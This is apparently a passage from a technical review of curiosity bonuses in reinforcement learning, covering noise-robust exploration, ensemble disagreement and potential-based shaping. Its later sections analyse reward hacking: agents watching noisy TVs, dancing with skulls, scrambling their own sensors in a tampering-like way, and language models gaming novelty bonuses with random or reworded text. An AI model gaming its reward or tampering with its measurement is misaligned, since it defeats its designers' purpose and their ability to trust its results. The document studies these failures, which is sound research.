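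Seitzer and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, which is treated as a constant during training. With β = 1, the best guess is trained as it would be with ordinary squared error. Setting β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between accurate guesses and accurate variances. Seitzer and colleagues did not test this change in a curious agent.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that variance estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, so the bonus may become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where it matters most. An underestimate makes a new television attractive for a while, and an overestimate can turn the agent away from a doorway it has never entered. The researchers report that some randomness in the agent's choices, together with clipping in MiniGrid, compensated for misleading bonuses in practice.

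One way to separate noise from what a model has yet to learn is to observe the same situation twice. Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of independent outcomes, giving it one as input while it predicts the other. If a fair coin is tossed each time to decide whether a door opens, the first outcome doesn't help predict the second. If the door is always open or always shut, but the model hasn't learned which, the first outcome determines the second. How much the first outcome improves the prediction of the second therefore measures how much the model has yet to learn.

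Ordinary data contain only one outcome for each situation. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on such data can estimate its total uncertainty but can't divide it into noise and ignorance without an assumption about how the data arise. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent sees many repeated outcomes because it visits each of the 900 cells an average of 39 times in 35,000 steps. In a video game or a real building, almost every camera image is new, so the agent has to assume that similar images are equally noisy.

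## Disagreement among models and information gain

Suppose one door opens on the toss of a fair coin, and another is either always open or always shut, but the agent doesn't yet know which. Surprisal is 0.69 nats at both doors, so it can't distinguish them. The agent learns everything about the fixed door from one look, but nothing from another toss of the coin. Information gain rewards the agent for what it learns, so it distinguishes the two.

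### What information gain measures

Let θ stand for everything the agent is unsure of about how its environment works, such as the right weights for its forward model. The agent assigns a probability to each possible θ and updates these probabilities after every transition. The information gain is the divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones:

information gain = KL(new beliefs about θ ‖ old beliefs about θ)

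At the fixed door, the agent's probabilities for "always open" and "always shut" go from ½ each to 1 and 0, an information gain of 0.69 nats. At the coin-operated door, an agent that already knows the coin is fair has zero gain, because the outcome doesn't change its beliefs.

An agent can also work out how much it expects to learn before it acts. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, prove that

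expected information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

where the averages are over all the models the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. For the fixed door, one model is certain of "open" and the other of "shut". Their average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction alone has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 0.69. For the fair coin, every model predicts 50/50 and both terms are 0.69. The subtraction removes the noise, much as a noise-subtracting bonus does, but both terms come from the agent's own beliefs, so it doesn't need to see the outcome.

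If the agent doesn't know the coin's bias, it learns something about it from watching. After n flips, the next flip provides about 1/(2n) nats of information about the bias, or 0.005 nats after 100 flips. A noisy television therefore provides a little information at first, while the agent is learning how random it is.

### Beliefs about every weight

Nobody can calculate exact beliefs about the weights of a large neural network. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates them by giving each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation σ. After each transition, the agent calculates how training on it would change the curves. The bonus is the total divergence between the new and old curves. If σ stays at 0.1 and the mean moves by 0.05, that weight contributes 0.05²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.125 to the bonus.

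The same error changes an uncertain weight more than a certain one, so the bonus tends to be large while the network has much to learn. When the agent watches a noisy television, each random frame still produces an error that can change the weights. The bonus fades there only if the weights' standard deviations shrink as data accumulate.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three control tasks that gave a reward only at the goal: driving a car out of a valley, swinging up a pole, and making a simulated cheetah run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never reached the goal. A bonus for the Bayesian network's raw prediction error also did badly, while VIME reached the goal in most cases. This is good evidence that information gain can guide exploration better than prediction error. But the observations contained at most 20 numbers and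 no task had a noisy television, so the experiments provide little evidence about noise in images.

The same work connects information gain to learning progress. Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding an agent when learning lets it describe its past experience more briefly. Houthooft and colleagues show that, with exact beliefs, this reward is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. They tried both versions and found no significant difference. The theorem behind Learning Progress Monitoring is a similar result, but it gives only a lower bound.

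### Five models instead of one

An approach that uses less computation is to train several ordinary networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues took the idea for their 2019 method from Query by Committee, a 1992 technique in which a person labels the examples that a group of classifiers disagrees on most.

Their agent has five forward models. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement, so that some transitions appear several times in a sample and others not at all. This kind of resampling is called bootstrapping. The bonus is the variance of the predictions:

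iₜ = ⅕ Σₖ ‖fₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

Here fₖ is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average of all five. If the models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a single feature, the bonus is 0.08. If further training brings them to 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the bonus falls to 0.0002.

The models disagree in a new corridor because they haven't been trained on any data from it. In a familiar corridor, they all predict the right answer. At the one-pixel television, they all approach 0.5, the prediction with the lowest squared error. Disagreement estimates only the variance part of the squared error, which is 0.25/n after n flips, so it falls to about 0.025 after 10 flips and 0.0025 after 100.

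The disagreement bonus also leaves out error from model bias, so it should fade when a robot shakes a bunch of keys. Five networks that are too weak to predict where each key will land can still converge on the same average prediction, and the bonus then gives the robot no reason to keep shaking the keys. The bonus should fade in the same way for remote controls, slipping wheels and the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, as long as the models' predictions have time to converge.

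The agent compares the models' predictions rather than their errors because models can disagree widely and still be equally wrong. If the truth is 0.5 and two models predict 0.2 and 0.8, both are off by 0.3. Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding the variance of the errors instead on Atari games, and the agent did much worse.

Disagreement is only a rough substitute for information gain. When the disagreement D is small compared with the noise variance v, the expected information gain is about D/(2v). Suppose one television has a noise variance of 0.25 and another has 0.01. After 10 visits to each, the expected information gain is about 0.05 nats at both, but the disagreement is 0.025 at the first and 0.001 at the second. An agent rewarded for disagreement therefore prefers the noisier television for a while, though it will eventually leave both.

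### A reward that doesn't depend on what happens next

The agent can calculate disagreement from the current observation and the action, without the next observation. Disagreement depends on the action only through the agent's own networks, so during training the agent can calculate directly whether a small change to the action, such as pushing an object slightly further to the left, would raise the bonus. To calculate a prediction error, the agent has to act and observe the result. It has no formula for how the environment responds, so it must learn by trial and error which actions raise the bonus.

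Training alternates between updating the models to predict better and updating the policy to increase their disagreement, with the other held fixed each time. Planning several steps ahead this way requires feeding predictions back into the models, so errors build up. Pathak and colleagues used the method only for short tasks. In a simulation with one object on a table, a robot arm learned to touch the object about ten times as fast with direct gradients as with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adding the gradients to PPO also sped up learning in the racing game Enduro.

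### From digits to a robot arm

On noisy MNIST, the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both kinds of transition. In the Unity maze, where agents now started from random places, disagreement did about as well as prediction error when there was no television and better when there was one. On ordinary Atari games, which have little randomness, it matched or slightly beat the other bonuses in most cases.

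Disagreement also outperformed the other bonuses in Atari games with sticky actions, though in Pong it started more slowly than prediction error. Pathak and colleagues write that the game executes either the chosen action or the previous one "with equal probability", a repeat rate of 50%. The usual rate, from the 2017 proposal they cite, is 25%. Either the test was unusually noisy or the description is imprecise, so these scores are hard to compare with those from other sticky-action experiments.

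The last experiment used a real robot arm with three objects on a table. For each action, the robot chose one of 224 × 224 positions, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push, which gives about 1.6 million possible actions. It trained on 20 objects without task reward and learned to make contact within 1,000 attempts. Pathak and colleagues then tested the policies on 10 objects that the robot had never handled, for 80 steps each.

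| Policy | Steps in which the robot touched an object |
|---|---|
| Disagreement, trained with direct gradients | 67% |
| Random actions | 17% |
| Prediction error, trained with REINFORCE | 1% |

The result shows that disagreement can work on a physical robot with very little data, but not how much of the advantage comes from the bonus, because the training method also differed. The prediction-error policy's 1% is well below random, so that policy had collapsed, and the simulation suggests that REINFORCE was a large part of the reason.

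### Planning to disagree

A bonus normally guides an agent only after the agent has found something new by chance. The agent then keeps returning to that place until the bonus wears off, and has to unlearn the habit. Shyam and colleagues avoid this by using the models as a simulator. Their agent, MAX, searches for a sequence of actions with high expected information gain, which it can calculate even for places it has never visited.

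"Model-Based Active Exploration" tests its method, MAX, on a chain of 50 states. The agent starts near the left end and has 59 steps per episode, and in about half the states the "left" and "right" actions are swapped. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two other methods had tried 40% of them after 60 episodes. One of those methods had a perfect record of which transitions were new, so MAX's advantage came from planning rather than from a better measure of novelty.

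Next, they turned the leftmost state into a trap, where any action was equally likely to leave the agent in place or move it one state to the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. Its three models had trained on conflicting outcomes for the same input, so they kept disagreeing about the trap's probabilities. This false disagreement was right beside the starting point and stronger than the real disagreement further along.

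MAX did better in a noisy continuous task, where a simulated four-legged robot explored a U-shaped maze. With 32 models, it reached the far end in 40 episodes, by which time the agents that didn't plan were about halfway. Shyam and colleagues attribute prediction error's poor result to the noise.

Planning with images requires a more compact description of the world. Plan2Explore, the method in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), first trains a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers. Several small networks then each predict the next list, and the agent trains its policy on experience simulated by the world model to reach places where those predictions differ. On 20 control tasks, the agent explored from camera images without any reward and then learned the tasks inside its world model. The agent's results were the best at the time, with and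 without further practice on the tasks.

### Counting each discovery once

A planning agent can also count the same discovery twice. Shyam and colleagues found that MAX sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states, because it calculated the gain from each visit as if it would learn nothing from the earlier ones. Plan2Explore has the same weakness, since it scores every imagined step separately.

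Joseph and colleagues developed Conditional Information Gain (CIG) to correct this. The information from a whole sequence equals the sum of what each step adds to the agent's past data and to the earlier steps in the sequence. Their reward for an imagined step is

rₜ = log(Dₜ + N − Eₜ)

where Dₜ is the disagreement among five models, N is an estimate of the noise, and Eₜ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps already account for. Suppose Dₜ is 1 at two successive steps and N is 0.1. The first step earns log 1.1, or 0.10. If the models disagree in exactly the same way at the second step, E is 1/1.1 and the reward drops to −1.66. If they disagree about something unrelated, E is 0 and the agent earns 0.10 again. Plan2Explore would give both steps the same reward in either case.

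If five models stand for all the possible worlds, one observation may be enough to show which is right. The agent can then learn at most log 5, or 1.61 nats, in total, and later steps earn no reward. Joseph and colleagues avoided this by summing the disagreement over all features instead of tracking each direction separately. The resulting reward is no longer a strict bound on information gain, but without the change, the agent's coverage of a maze stopped growing early in training.

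They compared CIG with six other bonuses on twelve tasks, including their five with action-triggered noise. All the bonuses used the same world model, with five runs per task. On the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, every bonus except CIG and Plan2Explore fell to almost no successes. Those that fell included RND and a bonus that multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a measure of novelty within the episode. CIG had more successes than Plan2Explore on all three tasks.

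When the simulated robot could repaint the maze walls, CIG kept nearly all its coverage but Plan2Explore lost some. Joseph and colleagues write that both methods are "immune to the distractor by construction", but this result contradicts that claim for Plan2Explore. The agent spends time on the walls until the models learn the average of the random colours. CIG's noise estimate may help by making small disagreements matter less. However, it is one number for the whole environment, so it can't correct for some places being noisier than others. Removing it also made no clear difference in a test on the maze without distractors.

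CIG's advantage was also large in some tasks without noise, such as a row of seven rooms, where it had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. Across all twelve tasks, its estimated probability of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79. CIG was not the best in every task. A bonus for visiting varied states had about twice as many successes as CIG in the noise-free obstructed maze, and the combined bonus that failed in MiniGrid did best in the noisy button puzzle, a result that Joseph and colleagues could not explain.

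### When models agree or disagree for the wrong reasons

Disagreement among models works as a curiosity reward if the models differ where data are scarce, agree where data are plentiful, and reach agreement soon enough to be useful, but any of these conditions can fail.

Models of the same design can make the same wrong prediction. If five models all predicted that the next frame would look like the current one, as Stadie and colleagues' model did at first, they would agree about what is behind an unopened door, and the agent would get little reward for opening it. Different starting weights make this less likely but don't rule it out.

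A single network with dropout can produce varied predictions with less computation than several networks, because dropout switches off a random part of the network each time. Pathak and colleagues found that it performed worse than five separate models in sticky-action Atari, and suggested that it estimates uncertainty poorly. This is likely because the share of the network switched off stays the same however much data the agent has collected, so the predictions may keep varying in familiar places.

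Bootstrapping helps the models differ in new places, but it also makes them differ about noise. Five models that average the same coin flips agree exactly, but if each averages its own sample, they need many flips to agree, and with a constant step size they never fully do. When each update moves a prediction a tenth of the way towards a flip drawn separately for that model, the disagreement settles at about 0.01. That is far below the prediction error of 0.25, but it could still exceed the bonus in a nearly familiar corridor. Joseph and colleagues gave all five models the same data and relied on different starting weights to make them disagree.

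The models take longer to converge when there is more noise to average. For black-and-white static on an 84-by-84-pixel screen, the pixel variances add up to 1,764, so the total disagreement is about 1,764/n and stays above 1 until the models have averaged more than 1,700 frames. Real networks may need longer because they also take the random picture as input, and until they learn to ignore it, each new picture can cause new disagreement.

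In the MountainCar test by Hou and colleagues, disagreement's coverage fell by a third when the agent could trigger noise. Each observation was only two numbers, so the number of dimensions can't explain this drop. The random readings may have looked like real positions and speeds, which would give the models contradictory examples of how the car moves. Hou and colleagues argue more generally that agents with uncertainty-based bonuses eventually escape noise, but waste a lot of experience first.

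Training several models also takes more computing power. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) points out that a vision model for a robot often fills a whole graphics processor, so 32 models could need 32 processors. In its tests, MAX and similar methods did significantly worse when limited computing power meant using fewer models. However, the paper proposes a rival method, and Pathak and colleagues got good results with five models. Plan2Explore and CIG reduce the computation by having small networks predict the world model's compressed features instead of images.

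The extra computation may bring little benefit where there is no noise to avoid. In the robot benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, ICM did best when agents received images. When agents received exact positions and speeds instead and explored for 100,000 steps first, disagreement had a higher average score than ICM on six of eight walking tasks, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

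## The noisy TV as reward hacking

An agent that watches static can collect more prediction error than one that explores a whole building, while learning almost nothing. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward as written without achieving what its designer wanted. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) discusses the noisy TV alongside older examples. In one, a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it rode in small circles. In another, a football robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

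### The argument

The case for putting the noisy TV in the same category has four premises:

1. The designer wants the agent to cover the environment or learn how it works.
2. Neither is easy to measure during training, so the designer uses prediction error as a proxy.
3. The proxy and the goal separate wherever the agent can't reduce the error.
4. A good learning algorithm finds such a place and stays there.

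Published experiments support the first premise, since researchers judge curious agents by results that play no part in the bonus. For example, Burda and colleagues trained RND agents without game reward, then reported the score and the number of rooms found, and noted that the agents were optimising neither. The second premise describes how the bonus works, and the third follows from the noise floor.

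The fourth is less certain, because the agent has to come across the noise and the bonus has to outweigh any task reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes a minimal test in which an agent moves left or right along a row of eight states, with a reward only in the last. In the second and third states, a "watch TV" action sends it at random to one of those two. The agent's model can predict the result only half the time, so watching earns an average bonus of η/4 per step, where η is the bonus's weight. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably settled on watching TV. Its combined reward was high, but its task reward was almost zero.

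In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, under which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Prediction error is hackable in this sense, because an agent that stays at the television instead of walking to a distant new corridor can earn more bonus while exploring less. But Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all random policies are allowed, any proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. Their definition therefore doesn't show which proxies will cause trouble in practice.

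### Objections

An agent that keeps watching the noisy TV is doing exactly what its reward encourages, and so is the agent in the bicycle example. Both still count as reward hacking, because the definition concerns a mismatch between the reward and its purpose. The word "hacking" suggests a dishonest agent, but the definition doesn't require the agent to have intentions.

The objection is harder to answer when there is no task. Lidayan and colleagues define reward hacking as settling on behaviour that maximises the combined reward to the detriment of the real reward, so an agent without a real reward can't meet the definition. But an experiment can have a purpose without a task reward. If researchers set out to make an agent explore and it stops exploring, it has failed by their own standard, though they need to state that standard in advance. In Bank Heist, the score rose as exploration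 fell, so a researcher who wanted a high score and one who wanted exploration would disagree about whether the agent had failed.

A third explanation, that the model is at fault and the reward is fine, is plausible for the robot with the bunch of keys, since a better model might learn to predict them. It is wrong for real randomness, which even a perfect model can't predict. Changing the bonus can also stop the agent from watching the television without improving the model's predictions. For example, the disagreement and learning-progress bonuses can both fade there even though their forward models can't predict the next channel. When the model is merely too weak, it seems fair to blame either the model or the reward.

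### Is the remote control a form of tampering?

In reward tampering, also called wireheading, the agent interferes with the mechanism that calculates its reward. A curious robot would be tampering if it edited its stored bonuses or damaged its forward model so that the model could no longer learn. An agent that uses a remote control to put unpredictable pictures on a TV is doing ordinary reward hacking, because it produces prediction errors by changing the world that the reward is supposed to measure. The camera records each picture correctly, and the forward model's errors are real.

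In some of the standard tests, the agent's behavior is closer to tampering. In the noisy MountainCar test, the agent earns its bonus by scrambling its own position and velocity readings, though nothing random happens to the car itself. A common example of similar behavior is a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

Curiosity also blurs the distinction, unlike a game score. The forward model trains on the agent's experience, so the agent's choices affect the size of its future bonuses. An agent that planned far enough ahead might avoid a room until its model had forgotten it, then return to collect the bonus again.

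### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall!. Burda and colleagues call this behavior "dancing with skulls" and suggest that it happens because dangerous states are hard to reach, so they are rare in the agent's experience and still earn a bonus.

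Their record of the bonus during one episode fits this explanation. Eight of the labelled spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four when it lost a life. However, they did not test the explanation directly, and they observed the behaviour itself by watching agents play.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls dancing with skulls a version of the noisy-TV problem. In both cases the agent stays in one place to collect the bonus, but the causes differ. The agent near the skull is seeking rare screens, as its designers intended, and RND's bonus there should fade with enough visits. Whether this is hacking depends on what the agent gives up. An agent that could find nothing else would lose little by jumping over a skull. But most agents had not finished the first level, and they could have spent that time looking for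 the way out. Dancing with skulls is therefore hacking, but a weaker case of it than the television.

The safety implications are the same whether or not the noisy TV counts as reward hacking. A state may be rare because agents seldom survive in it, and a bonus for rare states then encourages the agent to approach danger. RND also gives the agent less reason to avoid dying, because its intrinsic return continues after "game over". That makes sense in a video game but not for a robot that could fall down a staircase. Even a bonus that ignored noise perfectly could encourage the agent to approach danger, because models' predictions also tend to differ in situations that are rare in their training data. The designer has to prevent harm by other means, such as penalties or limits on what the agent may do.

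One such penalty is for surprise. Lidayan and colleagues explain that this can keep a driverless car away from erratic vehicles. But if the penalty also covered surprise at the changing advertisements in Times Square, a driverless taxi would take needless detours to avoid the area. In a safe environment, an agent with this penalty may stare at a wall.

### Rewarding changes in a quantity

Another remedy keeps the measure of curiosity but changes how it enters the reward. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in potential. For a step from s to s′, the bonus is

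F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 10 at the television and 2 in the corridor. If γ were 1, the agent would gain 8 by turning to the television, gain nothing by watching it, and lose 8 by turning away. The table uses γ = 0.9 and compares an agent that stays in the corridor with one that turns to the television, watches for one step and turns back.

| Step | Visits the television | Stays in the corridor |
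|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −8.2 | −0.2 |
| Discounted total | −0.542 | −0.542 |

An agent that never turns away gains nothing either. It earns 7 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of −2, the same as staying in the corridor forever.

The totals match because the potentials cancel in pairs. Over T steps,

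Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, and the other term shrinks to zero as T grows. The bonus therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, along with the result that no other kind of bonus can guarantee it without further knowledge of the environment. If episodes end, the designer must set the final potential to zero, or the agent could gain extra reward by finishing in front of the television.

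*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows what can happen when a bonus rewards rises in potential but ignores falls. In the paper's grid world, an agent could earn about 2 in discounted reward by moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells, roughly as much as by reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this kind of bonus learned the task.

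Because the shaping rewards cancel, potential-based shaping can't replace prediction error in experiments where curiosity is the only reward: exploring and watching television would earn the same total. In its basic form, the method also requires a potential that depends only on the current state, but a curiosity bonus depends on what the agent has learned.

### Extending the idea to learning agents

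Lidayan and colleagues treat the agent's whole history as part of its state. They call the result a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A policy in a BAMDP is an entire learning algorithm, which uses everything the agent has observed so far to choose the next action. The bonus becomes

F = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

where hₜ is the history up to time t. The potentials cancel as before, so the best learning algorithm stays the best. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that only bonuses of this form can guarantee it.

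That theorem applies to meta-learning, in which one program searches for a good learning algorithm. An ordinary agent searches for a policy, and some policies may end an episode with a higher potential than others. For these agents, Lidayan and colleagues prove a second theorem, which requires the potential to have an upper limit and never fall. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising. After that, any policy that maximises the combined reward is nearly the best for the real reward too. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. Its proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so an episode that ends early needs a correction.

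Prediction error doesn't meet these conditions, because it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two potentials. The first is a model's error on the current state, similar to RND, but the model isn't trained during the episode. This is an ordinary potential, so when the agent turns away from the television, it loses the reward it gained by turning towards it. The second is the best accuracy that the forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, smoothed over time. Watching television can't keep raising that accuracy.

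In the row of eight states, the converted bonus helped the agent find the real reward sooner and did not trap it at the television. Each potential also worked alone. The theory explains why the agent avoided the trap, but the faster learning is weaker evidence for the bonus because Lidayan and colleagues wrote the fixed model by hand. They set its error to 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. The potential was therefore higher near the reward, which gave the agent a hint that a real curiosity model might not provide.

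For larger problems, they suggest updating the fixed model and the set of transitions from time to time, but never within an episode. The set also has to stay the same long enough for the accuracy to level off. They did not test this version on images.

A test of the general approach used MountainCar, where the car has to build up speed by first climbing the slope opposite the goal. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential prevented the hack but didn't help the agent learn. Using the greatest distance reached so far instead prevented the hack and helped the agent learn, on average over 10 runs.

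### Preserving the best policy is not enough

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes ways to convert an existing bonus into a potential-based one automatically. The simplest method gives the agent its bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total at the last step of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that information doesn't lose all its value when an episode ends.

Long episodes cause a practical problem too. The agent discounts the final penalty, so the method has to enlarge it to cancel the earlier bonuses. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it multiplies the penalty by about 23,000. Forbes and colleagues tested this correction and two alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge in 2025, running each version only once. Agents with the correction never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better but still did significantly worse than plain RND.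 A third method reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its score was good at first, then fell sharply as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

The new method, ADOPS, estimates the value of each action from the game's reward alone. It adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would make a worse action look at least as good as the current policy, or a good action look worse. A version that introduced the correction gradually beat plain RND over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The result is promising but only just significant, and it comes from one game. The theoretical guarantee also depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent doesn't have before it has found the rewards.

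Even a correct guarantee applies only to the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. It can also make learning more dangerous, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar found in a grid with a strip of lava. One of their potentials, based on straight-line distance, rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava because lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned 0.12.

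Over a whole episode, the bonuses have the same discounted total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so stepping into the lava is never the best policy. But an agent that has just started training responds strongly to the bonuses for single steps. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often as agents without it. The guarantee doesn't prevent these deaths, just as a bonus that ignores noise doesn't stop an agent from dancing with skulls.

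### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model has a built-in remote control, since it can always produce text that nobody has seen before. Researchers face this problem when they add curiosity to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program checks each final answer. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward answers that the model itself considers improbable. For an answer of T tokens, or pieces of text, the bonus is

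B = −(1/T) Σₜ log π(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, q)

where π is the model's probability for token oₜ given the question q and the earlier tokens. For answers of a fixed length, the average bonus equals the model's own entropy per token. Without any other reward, the best strategy would therefore be to pick every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would earn 11.5 nats per token forever.

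Dai and colleagues call this risk reward hacking. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the correctness reward's size, so if a wrong answer earns a negative reward, the bonus can't make the total positive. They also reduce the bonus's weight during training. With both limits, the bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6. When the weight stayed constant, the average remained at 48.2, so the cap alone was not enough to make the bonus useful.

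A stricter rule gives the bonus only to correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) both do this, and the second also caps the bonus at 20% of the maximum base reward. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* reports that training became unstable when every answer could earn an RND bonus, because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". Restricting the bonus to correct answers ensured that every correct answer earned more than any wrong one.

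This removes the incentive to write random text but leaves subtler ways to earn the bonus. A model can make a solution appear novel by rewording it, without finding a new method. In the RLVR experiments, adding the bonus directly to training made answers more varied but lowered mathematics scores compared with training without it. The model also did worse on tests of general abilities than it had before this training. The checker evaluates only mathematical answers, so it can't penalise damage to other abilities.

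The RLVR method, ExpDis, therefore gives the bonus to a separate explorer model that nobody will use afterwards. The explorer can still hack its bonus, but a filter rejects wrong answers, overlong answers and repetitive loops, then keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem. A student model learns only from these solutions, at most 500 per round, and then trains on correctness alone. One round beat DAPO, the standard algorithm, even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps, and the student avoided the general decline.
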